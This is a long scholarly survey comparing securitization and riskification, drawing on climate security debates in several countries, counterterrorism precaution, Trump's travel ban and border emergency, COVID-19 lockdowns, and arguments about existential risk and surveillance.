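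The researchers read documents by campaign groups and think tanks, along with 368 parliamentary debates: 170 from the US Congress, 88 from Germany, 60 from Mexico and 50 from Turkey. They recorded quotations for each of the six framings on a standard form, noted who cited whom, and interviewed about 20 people per country. They also planned to study newspapers but had not yet done so by 2014. The method works well for tracing how an argument moves from a think tank to a parliament, but less well for measuring how dominant the argument was, because the country accounts rely on selected quotations rather than counts.

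### The United States changes its framing

The American case is the most informative of the four because the dominant framing changed within one country. In *The Securitisation of Climate Change in the United States*, von Lucke (2015) examined congressional debates from 1989 to 2014 and found two phases. In the first, members of Congress spoke mainly about danger to people and the planet, and rarely about danger to the American state. They used the language of both threat and risk in the early years and leaned towards risk later in the 1990s.

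During this phase, the United States set up a large research programme on global change in 1990 and joined the United Nations climate convention, whose emissions commitments were voluntary. In 1998 it signed the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits. Von Lucke thinks security arguments helped win support for these treaties, though he grants that other influences mattered too. He also lists a 1987 climate law among the policies of this phase, but it predates the congressional debates he analysed, so those debates cannot explain it. The protocol never took effect in the United States. Members of Congress had repeatedly invoked the dangers of warming when discussing it, but opposition in the Senate prevented ratification, and the George W. Bush administration renounced it in 2001.

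The second phase accelerated in 2007, when CNA, a think tank with close links to the government, declared that climate change "poses a serious threat to America's national security". Other defence think tanks soon published similar reports. Von Lucke and colleagues explain that these organizations believed warming would affect the armed forces, and hoped the military's prestige would persuade conservatives who distrusted environmentalists. After informal talks with the think tanks, groups such as Greenpeace largely stayed out of the debate to avoid damaging the argument's credibility.

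Speakers now focused mostly on threats to territory. Even when they began with disease or water shortages abroad, they tended to end with the security of the United States. Between 2007 and 2010, members of Congress used this argument to support numerous climate bills, but no general climate law passed. The security agencies changed more. The defence department included climate change in its 2008 strategy and its major 2010 policy review, the navy formed a climate task force, and the CIA opened a centre for climate security in 2009. Planners studied how to protect bases from warming and prepare troops for disasters. Researchers call this "climatization", meaning that a climate problem enters the routines of an institution that previously dealt with other things.

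These claims presented climate change as a threat to the state, yet the measures were mostly contingency plans, risk assessments and stronger bases. By Corry's criteria, the claims belong to securitization and the effects largely to riskification. In 2013 the researchers gave the 2010 defence review as an example of territorial risk, but in 2014 they presented it as a result of a debate in which threat language prevailed. Both descriptions are defensible, since the first concerns the document and the second the campaign behind it. But people who count such cases could reach different totals depending on which part of the process they classify.

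Too much else changed between the two phases to conclude from comparing them that concern for people and the planet leads to treaties, while concern for national security leads to military planning. The Cold War had just ended when the first phase began, and officials were looking for new tasks. By the second, climate policy had become a dispute between the two parties, and anyone making a security argument had to overcome opposition that had barely existed in 1990.

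### Germany, Turkey and Mexico

German debate began with a warning of "climate catastrophe", which the German Physical Society issued in 1986 and the news magazine *Der Spiegel* made famous. The following year, parliament set up a commission on protecting the atmosphere, although its members were initially more concerned with the ozone layer. Speakers in parliament still used dramatic language in the 1990s, but they usually described a danger to future generations or distant regions and seldom named a specific threat. The project therefore places most German debate before 2000 nearer the risk end of the grid.

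Germans increasingly described climate change as a threat between 2005 and 2009, partly because of American influence. They still worried mostly about vulnerable people in Africa, Central Asia and small island states, and many explicitly rejected military solutions. The German armed forces did not publicly address the subject until 2011. An influential 2007 report by the government's advisory council on global change called for an energy transition (*Energiewende*) from fossil and nuclear energy to renewable sources.

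Von Lucke and colleagues count the *Energiewende* among the policies that resulted from these security debates. They offer little support for calling it an extraordinary measure. They cite critics who called German energy policy idealistic or even irrational, but a parliament can pass an expensive law through ordinary politics. German politicians had also focused on reducing emissions since the 1990s, before the security debate peaked. The country had well-funded climate research, a strong environmental movement rooted in opposition to nuclear power, and a Green party that governed in coalition from 1998 to 2005. Any of these could explain both the concern about climate risks and the support for renewable energy.

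In Turkey, securitization failed for lack of an audience. There were isolated attempts from about 2007, many by foreign governments, international organizations or people with links abroad. A retired general, Nejat Eslen, wrote in a newspaper that Turkey must recognize climate change as a serious security problem, and predicted conflicts over water in the Middle East. Military planners mentioned the subject in writing. But politicians mostly discussed droughts and water shortages without connecting them to climate change. The only related danger high on the security agenda was a possible dispute over water with Syria and Iraq.

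The researchers attribute the failure in Turkey to weak civil society, very few climate scientists, decades of unstable government and a suspicion that Western countries were applying a double standard. Turkey had long argued that it should not face the same obligations as richer states, and it joined the climate convention only in 2004 and the Kyoto Protocol in 2009. New climate offices opened while the country was seeking to join the European Union, which suggests that foreign policy mattered more than fear of warming. The case supports the Copenhagen School's point that a speaker cannot securitize an issue alone. It offers little evidence on whether a successful threat framing would have worked better than a risk framing, because neither took hold.

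Mexico ratified the climate convention in 1993, but the debate on climate security did not arrive there until around 2008, so it cannot explain the country's early reputation as a leader. In their 2016 book on the project, Diez, von Lucke and Wellmann ask whether Mexico is "a case of politicised securitisation". The phrase is almost a contradiction on the Copenhagen School's scale, since securitization is supposed to take an issue out of ordinary politics. It makes sense within the Tübingen framework, where securitization can include using a security argument to win support for a policy that then goes through the usual procedures. Classifying such a case by Corry's model would also require knowing whether speakers named a threat to survival or the conditions behind a possible harm.

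### Von Lucke and Foucault's forms of power

Von Lucke later rebuilt the framework around the ideas of the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who distinguished several ways of exercising power. Sovereign power works through commands and prohibitions, and can include force. Disciplinary power works by training and watching individuals until they follow a norm. Governmental power works by managing whole populations through statistics, incentives and probability calculations. Faced with repeated droughts abroad, a state might use sovereign power to close its border, disciplinary power to teach farmers approved irrigation methods, and governmental power to subsidize insurance for regions with a high chance of crop failure.

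Von Lucke first tried this approach in *Counter Securitization or Slippery Slope* (2014), which argued that even the less confrontational ways of linking climate and security can have harmful consequences. *The Securitisation of Climate Change and the Governmentalisation of Security* (von Lucke, 2020) applies it at length to the United States, Germany and Mexico. The approach helps with cases that the grid describes badly. An insurance scheme and a compulsory training programme might both belong in the risk column, but they treat the farmer very differently. Foucault's categories help identify who gains influence over whom, which Corry's three criteria leave vague.

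Part of the book's data comes from the Tübingen project, so the book is not an independent check on that project's results. In his dissertation, von Lucke mentions working on two similar projects at once. Three publications that report a strong role for defence think tanks in Washington may therefore draw on many of the same documents and interviews.

### Soldiers and civil servants in France and Britain

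Evidence from France suggests that risk language does not always keep the armed forces at a distance. In *Preparing the French military to a warming world*, Adrien Estève analysed what French military actors said about climate change after the 2015 Paris climate conference. He found that they retold existing stories about migration and armed conflict as stories about the climate, which made these problems seem more urgent and intense. They also adopted a risk-based approach to preventing the effects of warming on security, which emphasized uncertainty and let them link the climate to other problems, such as terrorism and illegal fishing.

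Estève concludes that both processes helped to legitimize military solutions and expand the armed forces' scope for intervention. The second process uses the language of riskification, because it concerns possible harms and their prevention, but it benefited the military, which people usually associate with threats. Estève studied discourse, so his results do not show how much French budgets or deployments changed.

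In *Implications of transforming climate change risks into security risks*, Chmutina, Fussey and colleagues analysed 70 official British documents that discussed climate change or climate-related hazards together with security. They also spent eight hours in January 2015 with 23 security experts and senior policymakers, who placed 116 influences on security policy on a timeline. The participants brought up the climate without being asked, and thought that particular floods and storms had changed policy more than long-term warming had.

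Chmutina and colleagues found that officials had begun to describe climate change as a security issue, but that practice, programmes and funding had not yet changed to match. Security documents concentrated on flooding, food and energy supplies, and economic damage, and largely ignored greenhouse gas emissions. Officials often called climate change a "risk multiplier", something that makes existing dangers worse. The researchers think this phrase suggests that existing methods are good enough and need only be applied more vigorously.

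They call the British case securitization and illustrate it with a diagram adapted from Corry, who wanted to distinguish securitization from riskification. Their evidence fits riskification better by his criteria, because officials wrote about managing future harm and did not seek exceptional powers. The riskification was incomplete, though, because officials did little about the condition that makes the floods worse. Since the sample includes only texts that mention both climate and security, it can show how officials connected the two, but not how much of British climate policy depended on that connection.

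### The United Nations and the European Union

Odeyemi (2021), in *Climate Risk and Climate Security*, compared three international institutions from 2001 to 2019: the United Nations climate convention, the European Union and the UN Security Council. None of them had an original mandate to define climate security. Odeyemi studied transcripts of relevant meetings, noting how the arguments changed over time, and interviewed ten experts for background. He looked for claims that fitted riskification or securitization, and for the influence of an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share knowledge and a view of how governments should use it.

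He found that this network had made both riskifying and securitizing moves in all three institutions. In his view, climate security was becoming an international norm and had reached the first stage, in which advocates try to persuade others to adopt it. His findings are useful evidence against accounts in which one institution frames climate change as a threat and another frames it as a risk. But because the two framings were present together, the study provides limited evidence about their effects.

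Odeyemi acknowledged serious disagreement but thought that the discourse seemed "unstoppable". That soon looked doubtful, at least in the Security Council, where Russia vetoed a draft resolution in December 2021 that would have made the effects of climate change a regular part of the council's work on conflict. According to *The challenges of the increasing institutionalization of climate security*, a 2024 commentary by Hardt, Jayaram and colleagues, states there have been divided over climate security since the first debate in 2007. Some opponents doubt that such an unrepresentative body should deal with the subject, and others suspect that climate security could justify intervention in poorer countries.

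Small island states show that strong language is a poor predictor of the measures that follow. They call climate change an existential threat, which is literally true for a country at risk of disappearing under the sea. But they ask other states for emission cuts and development aid rather than seeking emergency powers at home. A theory in which threats lead to exceptional measures therefore explains their language much better than their demands.

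### Recent official and professional assessments

Governments have continued to include climate change in their security documents. Germanwatch's *Climate Change as a Threat to Security* (2026) examines strategies and climate risk assessments from Germany, Britain, Norway, the Philippines, Kenya and Vanuatu, and statements by six international bodies, including NATO and the African Union. It finds that climate change is firmly established in these documents but that their main concerns are still the state and its stability. This places most of them on the territorial level of the Tübingen grid. It does not show whether they describe a threat or a risk, because a government can fear for its stability under either framing. Germanwatch, an environmental and development organization, also takes part in the German debate, and the Tübingen researchers named it among the think tanks that attracted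 a lot of media attention.

Iceland came closer to securitization in November 2025. Reuters, citing the climate minister, reported that the government had designated the possible collapse of a major system of Atlantic currents a national security concern and an existential threat. These currents carry warm water north, and without them Iceland could face much colder winters and sea ice that blocks shipping. The minister said it was the first time a specific climate phenomenon had come before the country's National Security Council in this way.

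The claim follows the grammar of securitization almost exactly, with a state as the referent object and its survival at stake. The reported response, however, was a riskifying programme to coordinate ministries, identify gaps in research and prepare for disaster. Iceland's small emissions help to explain this mixture. They are too small to affect the currents much, so the government can mainly work on domestic conditions, such as the country's dependence on imported food. The response could become securitizing if ministers later asked for powers they do not normally have.

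A British assessment of January 2026, *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and national security*, is harder to classify. It identifies six ecosystem regions that are strategically important to Britain, including the Amazon and Congo rainforests, and considers how their collapse could disrupt food supplies and cause instability abroad. Its title and concern for the nation suggest a territorial threat, but other features point to territorial risk. It names no enemy, the timing of any collapse is uncertain, and much of the danger comes from Britain's reliance on food from elsewhere, which is a constitutive cause in Corry's sense. An assessment is also only the first step in riskification, which requires a lasting programme to follow.

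The clearest example of riskification among these documents is *Planetary Solvency*, which the British professional body for actuaries published with scientists from the University of Exeter in January 2025. Actuaries calculate whether an insurer is solvent, meaning able to meet its obligations, and the report applied the same idea to the natural systems on which societies depend. It warned that the world economy could lose half its output between 2070 and 2090 if governments did not act, and criticized earlier assessments for leaving out tipping points, which made severe warming look affordable.

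The report recommends that governments manage these dangers continuously and start from the outcomes they most want to avoid, much as a regulator does with an insurance company. It does not identify an enemy or propose suspending the rules. The classification is imperfect because a loss on that scale sounds more like a threat to survival than an ordinary business risk, and because the actuaries have made only a riskifying move, since they cannot set up the programme they recommend.

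### Whether the framing changed the policy

Almost all this evidence concerns words and documents. To show that a framing affects policy, researchers would have to separate its effect from the influence of the people who chose it. American defence think tanks spoke about threats to the nation and wanted the armed forces to prepare for climate change, while German climate scientists spoke about long-term danger and wanted lower emissions. Policy in both countries was consistent with the framing, but it would also have been consistent if these groups had got what they wanted for other reasons.

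The framing itself may have had some effect in the American case. Many of the think tanks had also hoped to open the way for emission cuts, but the debate they started favoured adaptation, which was easier to fit into military planning. Von Lucke and colleagues suspect that securitization in general may have held back its own main goal, because it draws attention to conflicts and disasters in poor countries and away from emissions in rich ones. They also credit it with putting climate change on the agenda and bringing new allies together. Congress might have rejected the climate bills whatever their supporters had said, so the American case does not show whether the framing helped or hindered emission cuts.

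In *Security in Climate Change Discourse*, Hayes and Knox-Hayes compare American and European climate policy to study the conditions under which politicians turn to security arguments. They expressly do not claim that security language directly caused the difference between the two. This is a more cautious use of the same kind of evidence, and four countries with different economies, parties and armed forces hardly support a stronger claim.

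Emissions would be a poor measure of success without careful controls. The debate on climate security peaked in the United States and Germany between 2007 and 2009, just as the financial crisis reduced industrial production. Anyone who compared emissions before and after the peak might credit the security argument with a fall that the recession had caused. Preparedness is easier to check, because an observer can find out whether a base has a higher sea wall or a hospital has a plan for heatwaves. The threat framing was most successful in the US defence department, but Hardt and colleagues report that even there, officials have only selectively taken the climate threats the department identified into account in planning and decisions.

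## When risk management produces emergency measures

In the climate debate, politicians often spoke of threats to survival and then asked only for contingency plans. The reverse sometimes happened in counterterrorism after September 2001. Officials spoke of dangers that they could not measure and that might never appear, and governments responded with detention without trial, surveillance of whole populations and war. If the language of risk can justify such measures, riskification may not be a milder alternative to emergency rule.

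### Routine and exception

Van Munster contrasted the two modes in a 2005 paper on the war on terror. In securitization, leaders decide to suspend the rules to fight an enemy, as they might by closing a border after an attack. Risk management is administrative work in which officials sort people and goods by how dangerous they may be and adjust their checks to match. Scoring every visa applicant year after year would be an example.

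According to Floyd, Wæver and his colleagues recognize securitization only where an existential threat, emergency action and a break with the rules occur together, because otherwise they could not distinguish it from politicization. For example, a health minister might call obesity a threat to the nation and then propose a sugar tax. Parliament can debate the tax like any other, so an observer applying their requirement can classify the episode as ordinary politics despite the minister's dramatic language.

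Floyd also reports that this requirement poses a difficulty because people who securitize an issue in liberal democracies do not always turn to exceptional policies. Scholars therefore disagree about what counts as an exception. The Copenhagen School takes its view from the German legal theorist Carl Schmitt, for whom the exception is a decision that the executive takes alone. This narrow definition excludes emergency laws that a parliament passes by a large majority.

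Corry's model depends less on this contrast, because it rests mainly on the distinction between direct and constitutive causes. But it also pairs securitization with exceptional measures and riskification with precautionary ones. His critics argue that a precautionary measure can be exceptional too.

### From insurance to preventive war

Aradau and van Munster base their argument on the history of insurance. In nineteenth-century France, an injured worker could take his employer to court or join a protest against the factory system. Compulsory insurance made accidents a normal part of work, with a cost that statisticians could estimate and the state could spread across society. Nobody had to decide whether the factory system was just, and a risk was acceptable as long as the insurance fund could compensate for the damage.

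A catastrophic terrorist attack does not fit this arrangement. The damage may be beyond repair, and nobody can calculate how likely an attack is. Aradau and van Munster take these two conditions from the French scholar François Ewald, and argue that these conditions lead officials to add precaution to the older methods. Officials plan for the worst case, and they aim for zero risk because no fund could make good such a loss. Since they cannot wait for proof that someone is dangerous, they make the suspect prove that he is harmless.

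Some of the resulting policies are routine. Profiling works only if attackers have something in common, but the official report on the London bombings of July 2005 described the four bombers as "unexceptional". If anyone might be an attacker, surveillance has to cover everyone, and Aradau and van Munster give stop-and-search powers, biometric identifiers and identity cards as examples. O'Malley (2013), in *Uncertain Governance and Resilient Subjects in the Risk Society*, describes Louise Amoore's research on software that combines small pieces of data, such as a ticket paid for in cash, a choice of meal and a flight route, to suggest passengers to investigate. The software can be used without anyone establishing that these facts cause or even predict terrorism.

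Other policies are far from routine. Britain held foreign terrorist suspects indefinitely without trial in Belmarsh, a high-security prison. Aradau and van Munster cite a newspaper report of evidence that consisted of a pair of boots donated to Chechen rebels, and argue that under a rule of zero risk the quality of the evidence hardly mattered. They also treat the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq as precautionary measures. In 2004 the British prime minister, Tony Blair, defended the invasion of Iraq with reasoning that would justify a war whether or not the intelligence was accurate. He asked his critics whether they would rather he acted on intelligence that proved wrong or failed to act on intelligence that proved right.

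Shahar Hameiri and Lee Jones also point to Afghanistan as a war that governments justified by future risk. Afghanistan is a less clear example than Iraq because al-Qaeda had already attacked the United States from Afghan territory, and the American government claimed self-defence. An article on Progress in Political Economy about their book *Governing Borderless Threats* describes a slower kind of intervention. Powerful governments think that neither armies nor diplomats can deal with dangers that spread easily across borders, so they try to change domestic institutions in the countries where they expect those dangers to arise. This looks like riskification because it acts on underlying conditions, but the people whose laws and police are changed may find the policy exceptional even if the ministry funding it considers it routine.

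### How far precaution is to blame

O'Malley doubts that precaution usually has such extreme results. He thinks Ewald took an extreme view in writing that precaution requires people to imagine the worst, as though a malicious demon had hidden a disaster inside an innocent activity. In practice, O'Malley argues, precaution may encourage research into a suspect activity and start discussions between scientists, businesses and politicians. The European Commission, for instance, defined it in 2000 as a "reasoned and structured framework of action" for remedying scientific uncertainty.

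Both descriptions can be accurate, because precaution works under different conditions in different fields. A regulator who suspects a chemical can publish the evidence, the manufacturer can answer it, and further tests can reduce the uncertainty. An intelligence service keeps its evidence secret, so a suspect cannot refute it. Stern's *Precaution against Terrorism* notes that a mechanism existed to review precautions against health and environmental risks and to improve or reject them, but there was none for counterterrorism. This suggests that weak review caused much of the damage that critics attribute to precaution.

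The 9/11 Commission shows how worst-case thinking can enter a bureaucracy. It concluded that the government's most important failure was one of imagination and recommended making imagination routine. O'Malley objects that officials had imagined a vast number of possible attacks, and that the commission singled out the one that had come true. Richard Clarke, the national counterterrorism coordinator, said his worry about aircraft came more from Tom Clancy's novels than from intelligence warnings. An agency that had to act on every plot someone could imagine would always have reasons for new powers.

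To detain suspects at Belmarsh without trial, the British government had to set aside part of the European Convention on Human Rights, which it could do only by declaring a "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". That declaration is close to the grammar of securitization. Officials wanted to hold particular men partly because of uncertain future risk, but the legal basis for holding them was a claim about the nation's survival. In December 2004, most of the judges in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that an emergency existed. They still ruled that the detentions were disproportionate and discriminatory, because the law applied only to foreigners although British citizens could be just as dangerous.

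### The travel ban and the border emergency

In a 2020 case study, William Clapton tests the same distinction on two decisions by President Donald Trump. On 27 January 2017, a week after taking office, Trump barred most citizens of seven mainly Muslim countries from entering the United States for 90 days and suspended refugee admissions for 120 days. On 15 February 2019, he declared a national emergency at the Mexican border, which allowed him to use money intended for military construction to build border barriers. Congress had approved $1.375 billion for the barriers, much less than he wanted.

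Clapton emphasizes the language of uncertainty in the justifications for these measures. Trump's reason for the travel ban, for example, was that the government did not know enough about the danger. He did not claim to know of a plot by the people he excluded, and the order was supposed to give officials time to review how they checked applicants. During his campaign in 2015, he had called for a ban on Muslims entering the country until its representatives could "figure out what is going on".

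Clapton nevertheless counts both decisions as exceptional. In each case, Trump acted alone to override the normal treatment of travellers or public money, which fits the Copenhagen School's idea of the exception. The decisions are less clearly exceptional if an exception has to break the law. Trump relied on existing statutes both times, and in 2018 the Supreme Court upheld a later version of the travel ban by five votes to four. The classification therefore depends on whether a power can be exceptional when a legislature has granted it in advance.

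If exceptional measures can follow from claims about either threats or risks, they cannot show which kind of claim a speaker has made. Clapton therefore proposes to distinguish threats from risks by certainty and timing. A threat is a definite danger close at hand, and a risk is an uncertain future danger. Researchers can apply these criteria to a speech before they know what the government will do.

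The travel ban and the border emergency are best read as mixtures of riskification and securitization, because officials spoke of enemies as well as uncertainty. Uncertainty was more prominent in the travel ban, and talk of an enemy was more prominent in the border emergency. When Trump declared the emergency, he described "an invasion of our country" by drugs, traffickers and criminals. An invasion is a present danger with a hostile agent, so the episode may be securitization. Yet at the same event he said that he "didn't need to do this" and simply wanted to build the wall faster, which is hard to reconcile with an imminent threat to the nation.

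Corry could also object that the ban is a poor example of riskification because it excluded potential attackers, and an attacker is a direct cause of harm. The review of entry checks comes closer to his model, because weak checks are a condition that makes an attack possible. Clapton's cases therefore refute the idea that governments always manage risk through routine measures, but they are weaker evidence against a theory about programmes that change underlying conditions.

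Clapton's criteria also have a problem, because certainty and timing can lead to different classifications of the same threat. Rising seas are close to certain, but much of the damage is decades away, while a rumour of an attack next week may be false. Any rule for classifying such threats has to give priority to one criterion, and people who want emergency powers can appeal to whichever suits them.

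### COVID-19 lockdowns as a test

Whether the restrictions that governments imposed during the COVID-19 pandemic count as riskification or securitization depends on the criterion used. Morsut and Engen count lockdowns and compulsory masks as riskification. They accept that these were serious interventions but argue that people regarded them as legitimate because the authorities explained them openly.

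Other scholars classify the same measures as securitization. E-International Relations' *Applying Securitization's Second Generation to COVID-19* treats Britain and Serbia as countries that explicitly securitized the disease. Kirk and McDonald (2021), in *The Politics of Exceptionalism*, note that speakers commonly claimed to be "at war" with the virus and frequently linked this claim to the need for emergency responses, including national lockdowns and wider police powers. global-e also describes leaders who declared war on the virus while introducing "draconian restrictions".

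Events in the two countries support this reading, though not equally. In March 2020, Serbia's president, prime minister and speaker of parliament declared a state of emergency without a parliamentary vote. The government then imposed curfews and confined many older people to their homes. The constitution allows this kind of declaration when parliament cannot meet, but critics argued that parliament could have met. In Britain, Prime Minister Boris Johnson said that his government had to act "like any wartime government". Ministers issued the English lockdown rules under a 1984 public health law, which let them act before parliament had voted. The rules required them to review the restrictions at least every 21 days.

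The table sets out what each criterion suggests about the first lockdowns.

| Criterion | Evidence from the lockdowns | Classification it favours |
|---|---|---|
| **Language** | Leaders spoke of war | Securitization |
| **Measures** | Governments confined people to their homes and gave the police new powers | Securitization |
| **Timing** | The virus was already spreading | Securitization |
| **Certainty** | Nobody yet knew how many infected people would die | Riskification |
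| **Kind of cause** | The rules reduced contact between people, a condition that let the virus spread | Riskification |
| **Public acceptance** | Many people considered the rules legitimate | Either |

Morsut and Engen rely largely on acceptance, which cannot show whether a measure is riskification or securitization, because in the Copenhagen theory securitization succeeds precisely when an audience accepts it. Liu and Yen observe in *Why do individuals in democratic societies support stringent policies?* that people in some democracies voluntarily asked for strict rules. They also report that securitization scholars explain such restrictions by arguing that governments had persuaded people that the disease threatened national security. The same public support is thus used as evidence for both classifications.

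The choice between the two concepts depends on whether the measures set aside rules that would otherwise have bound the government. In normal times no minister can order healthy people to stay at home, so on this criterion the first lockdowns were exceptional and securitization describes them better. A defender of Morsut and Engen could answer that Britain acted under a law passed long before the pandemic, much as a city might follow its flood plan. This answer would be stronger if the law had set out the restrictions in advance, but it gave ministers broad powers and let them decide how to use them.

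Later measures were more like riskification. British shops and offices put up screens, marked distances on the floor and called themselves "covid-secure". *COVID-19 and the limits of critical security theory* (Holland and Jarvis 2024) uses these spaces as one of two episodes in the British response from which scholars can learn about theories of security. The term "covid-secure" applies the word "secure" to routine precautions that customers soon stopped noticing. A single label for the whole pandemic would obscure the change from stay-at-home orders to reopening routines.

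### When the possible loss has no limit

Emergency measures become easier to justify as the possible loss grows, and existential risk is the extreme case. A policy that reduces the probability of human extinction by one in a million saves, on average, 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom also counted future generations and used 10¹⁶ lives as a conservative estimate of how many people could still live on Earth. On that basis, the same tiny reduction saves

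0.000001 × 10¹⁶ = 10,000,000,000 lives.

A government that accepted this figure could defend a policy that killed millions of people now, even if the danger was very unlikely. If the loss is infinite, officials can't use expected loss to compare policies at all, because any probability above zero gives an infinite result. A policy that removed 99 per cent of the danger would leave the same expected loss as one that removed 1 per cent.

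This calculation considers only the danger the policy is meant to prevent. Suppose a global surveillance system reduced the chance of human extinction this century from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent but created a 1 per cent chance of a permanent world dictatorship. By Bostrom's definition, such a dictatorship could also be an existential catastrophe. If the two outcomes exclude each other, the total chance of catastrophe would rise from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent. Stern recommends this kind of comparison for counterterrorism, with officials assessing the risks a measure increases as well as those it reduces. Counting both does not make the figures reliable, but it means that the size of a possible loss does not automatically justify a measure to prevent it.

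Bostrom made the best-known argument for such a system in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most discoveries have been beneficial or mixed, but one day somebody may draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. In his example, if physicists in the twentieth century had found an easy way to make nuclear weapons from everyday materials, a few people among billions would have used them.

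Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals from secretly committing acts that nearly everyone condemns, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary widely, and some are destructive. If the hypothesis is true, Bostrom argues, a general ability to protect the world would require far more effective preventive policing and global governance. One of his illustrations is a system in which everyone wears a device that monitors what they do.

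A calculation shows why Bostrom thinks ordinary policing would be inadequate. Suppose that a million people could build such a weapon and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying to use it in any year. Even if the police stopped 99 per cent of attempts, the chance of at least one successful attack within a century would be about 63 per cent. They would have to stop 99.99 per cent to reduce that chance to 1 per cent. A government could also reduce it to 1 per cent without surveillance by keeping the number of people able to build the weapon down to 100. This would be the riskifying approach, like checks on orders for synthetic DNA. It works only if the weapon requires something that governments can control, and Bostrom's example assumes that everyday materials are enough.

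Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. He treats the danger as a reason for stronger policing and global governance, and the strength of that reason depends on how probable the hypothesis is. He also recognizes that the same institutions could help a tyrant. The argument is conditional, and someone who accepts every step can still reject universal surveillance.

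Hobson and Corry are more critical. They call the paper the most dramatic sign yet that uncritically embracing security thinking can lead to "pervasive planetary surveillance" and global preventive policing. Following Cremer and Kemp, they read Bostrom as advocating urgent exceptional measures against the conditions that make an existential threat possible. This reading overstates his conclusion because it leaves out the condition he attached. But they are right about how others could use the argument. No one can prove that a black ball will never appear, so a government that wanted the surveillance could always cite the possibility.

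They warn more broadly that an "all-pervasive" politics of risk and security could arise if governments treated preparation for every risk as a security matter. They grant that this might help societies prepare for distant dangers, but it could also produce a "deeper and wider securitisation than anyone would originally have wished for". Only a limited number of people carry out an attack, but the conditions that make it possible include schools that teach chemistry, open scientific journals and private conversation, so emergency powers over those conditions could reach almost anyone.

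### Combining the modes, and limiting them

Corry's distinction holds up against these objections if researchers use it to classify claims and ask separately what governments did. Speakers have presented dangers as existential threats or as uncertain future harms, and each presentation has led to both routine and exceptional measures.

| | Mainly routine measures | Exceptional measures |
|---|---|---|
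| **Presented as a threat** | American military planning for climate change | Serbia's first response to COVID-19 |
| **Presented as an uncertain risk** | The search for dangerous asteroids | The 2017 travel ban |

Riskification and securitization can also follow one another. A pandemic plan may give way to emergency orders, and the orders to a permanent testing programme. Most real policies will therefore fit neither ideal type perfectly. This makes it important to limit the powers themselves, since ministers can redescribe a danger more easily than courts or parliaments can withdraw powers already in use.

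Time limits are meant to keep emergencies from lasting too long. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. This limit is weak because renewal is easy. Presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran, which began in 1979, every year for more than four decades. Renewal would be less automatic if it required a new vote by the legislature. Riskification programmes have to last longer, but parliament can set expiry dates for individual powers within them, such as a power to enter homes without a warrant.

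Proportionality requires a government to show that a measure suits the danger and that a less harmful one would not work. The ruling on the Belmarsh detainees shows that judges can apply this test even after accepting that an emergency exists. The test can also limit precaution, but only if officials are willing to compare possible losses. A court cannot weigh a measure against a danger that the government treats as unlimited, so the government should have to state how much the measure would reduce the danger and what new dangers it would create.

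Independent review matters most for routine systems, because they offer no dramatic moment when people might object. Aradau and van Munster are pessimistic about reviews that only examine evidence. Critics had questioned whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and the sociologist Charles Tilly had pointed out that few groups had the money and training for an attack as large as that of September 2001. Such arguments have little effect on a leader who already admits the evidence is uncertain and acts anyway. Reviewers therefore also need to examine who has to prove what, whether the people affected can respond, and who will put things right if the suspicion is false. An airline passenger with a secret risk score needs to be able to find out about it and appeal it to someone outside the agency, even if no minister has declared an emergency.

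## Whether riskification takes politics out of catastrophe

A right of appeal helps an airline passenger who thinks her secret risk score is wrong, but it does little for someone who thinks the state should not score passengers at all, because the appeal body will consider only whether officials applied the method correctly. Many critics of risk management have this wider complaint, and they accuse it of depoliticization, which means removing a question from public contest, for example by treating it as a technical matter.

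The accusation that riskification takes politics out of catastrophe covers several processes. Experts may build value choices into their models. Officials may ask people in danger to adapt without naming those who produce the danger. Governments may leave individuals and communities to protect themselves, and politicians may warn of the end of the world but propose little more than a carbon market. These processes can occur separately. For example, a state that pays for every flood wall has kept its responsibility for protection, even if its engineers choose the sites in private.

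### Value choices inside a calculation

Suppose that warming will cause damage worth $1 trillion a century from now, and a government wants to know how much it should spend today to prevent it. Economists usually reduce future sums by a yearly discount rate *r*, so the damage counts today as

$1 trillion ÷ (1 + *r*)¹⁰⁰

For the same forecast of damage, the result is about $249 billion at a discount rate of 1.4 per cent, the rate usually associated with the economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government, and $7.6 billion at 5 per cent. People disagree about the rate partly over facts, such as how fast the economy will grow, and partly over the moral question of how much the welfare of people born later should count. A minister who sees only the final figure cannot tell that it depends on a moral choice.

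In *Democratising Risk*, first released in December 2021, Cremer and Kemp find similar choices in the study of existential risk. They call the field's dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and attribute three beliefs to it. Transhumanism holds that exploring forms of life beyond the present human one has value. The goal of total utilitarianism is the greatest total well-being, so adding happy people makes the world better. Strong longtermism holds that, in at least some situations, people ought to choose whatever is best for the far future. Someone who accepts all three will regard the loss of a vast, technologically advanced future as the worst thing that could happen. Cremer and Kemp describe this outlook as an ideal type and grant that individual researchers accept only parts of it.

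These beliefs can change which policy is better even when the probabilities stay the same. Suppose a government must choose between a policy that reduces the chance of human extinction by one in a million and one that will certainly save a million people now. The second policy saves more lives if only living people count, but the first is far better if all the future people in Bostrom's estimate count equally.

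Cremer and Kemp argue that the approach is unrepresentative, citing a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of whom were men. These figures suggest that only a minority favours the approach, but they are weak evidence of what most of the world's population wants from the far future. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge this gap and ask for more surveys and public deliberation.

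Cremer and Kemp also object to how researchers use probabilities. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six, a figure that includes outcomes such as permanent dystopia as well as extinction. He considered artificial intelligence the largest contributor and recommended research into making it safe. They ask why he did not recommend delaying or stopping its development instead. They suspect the reason is technological determinism, the assumption that people cannot prevent the development of a powerful technology.

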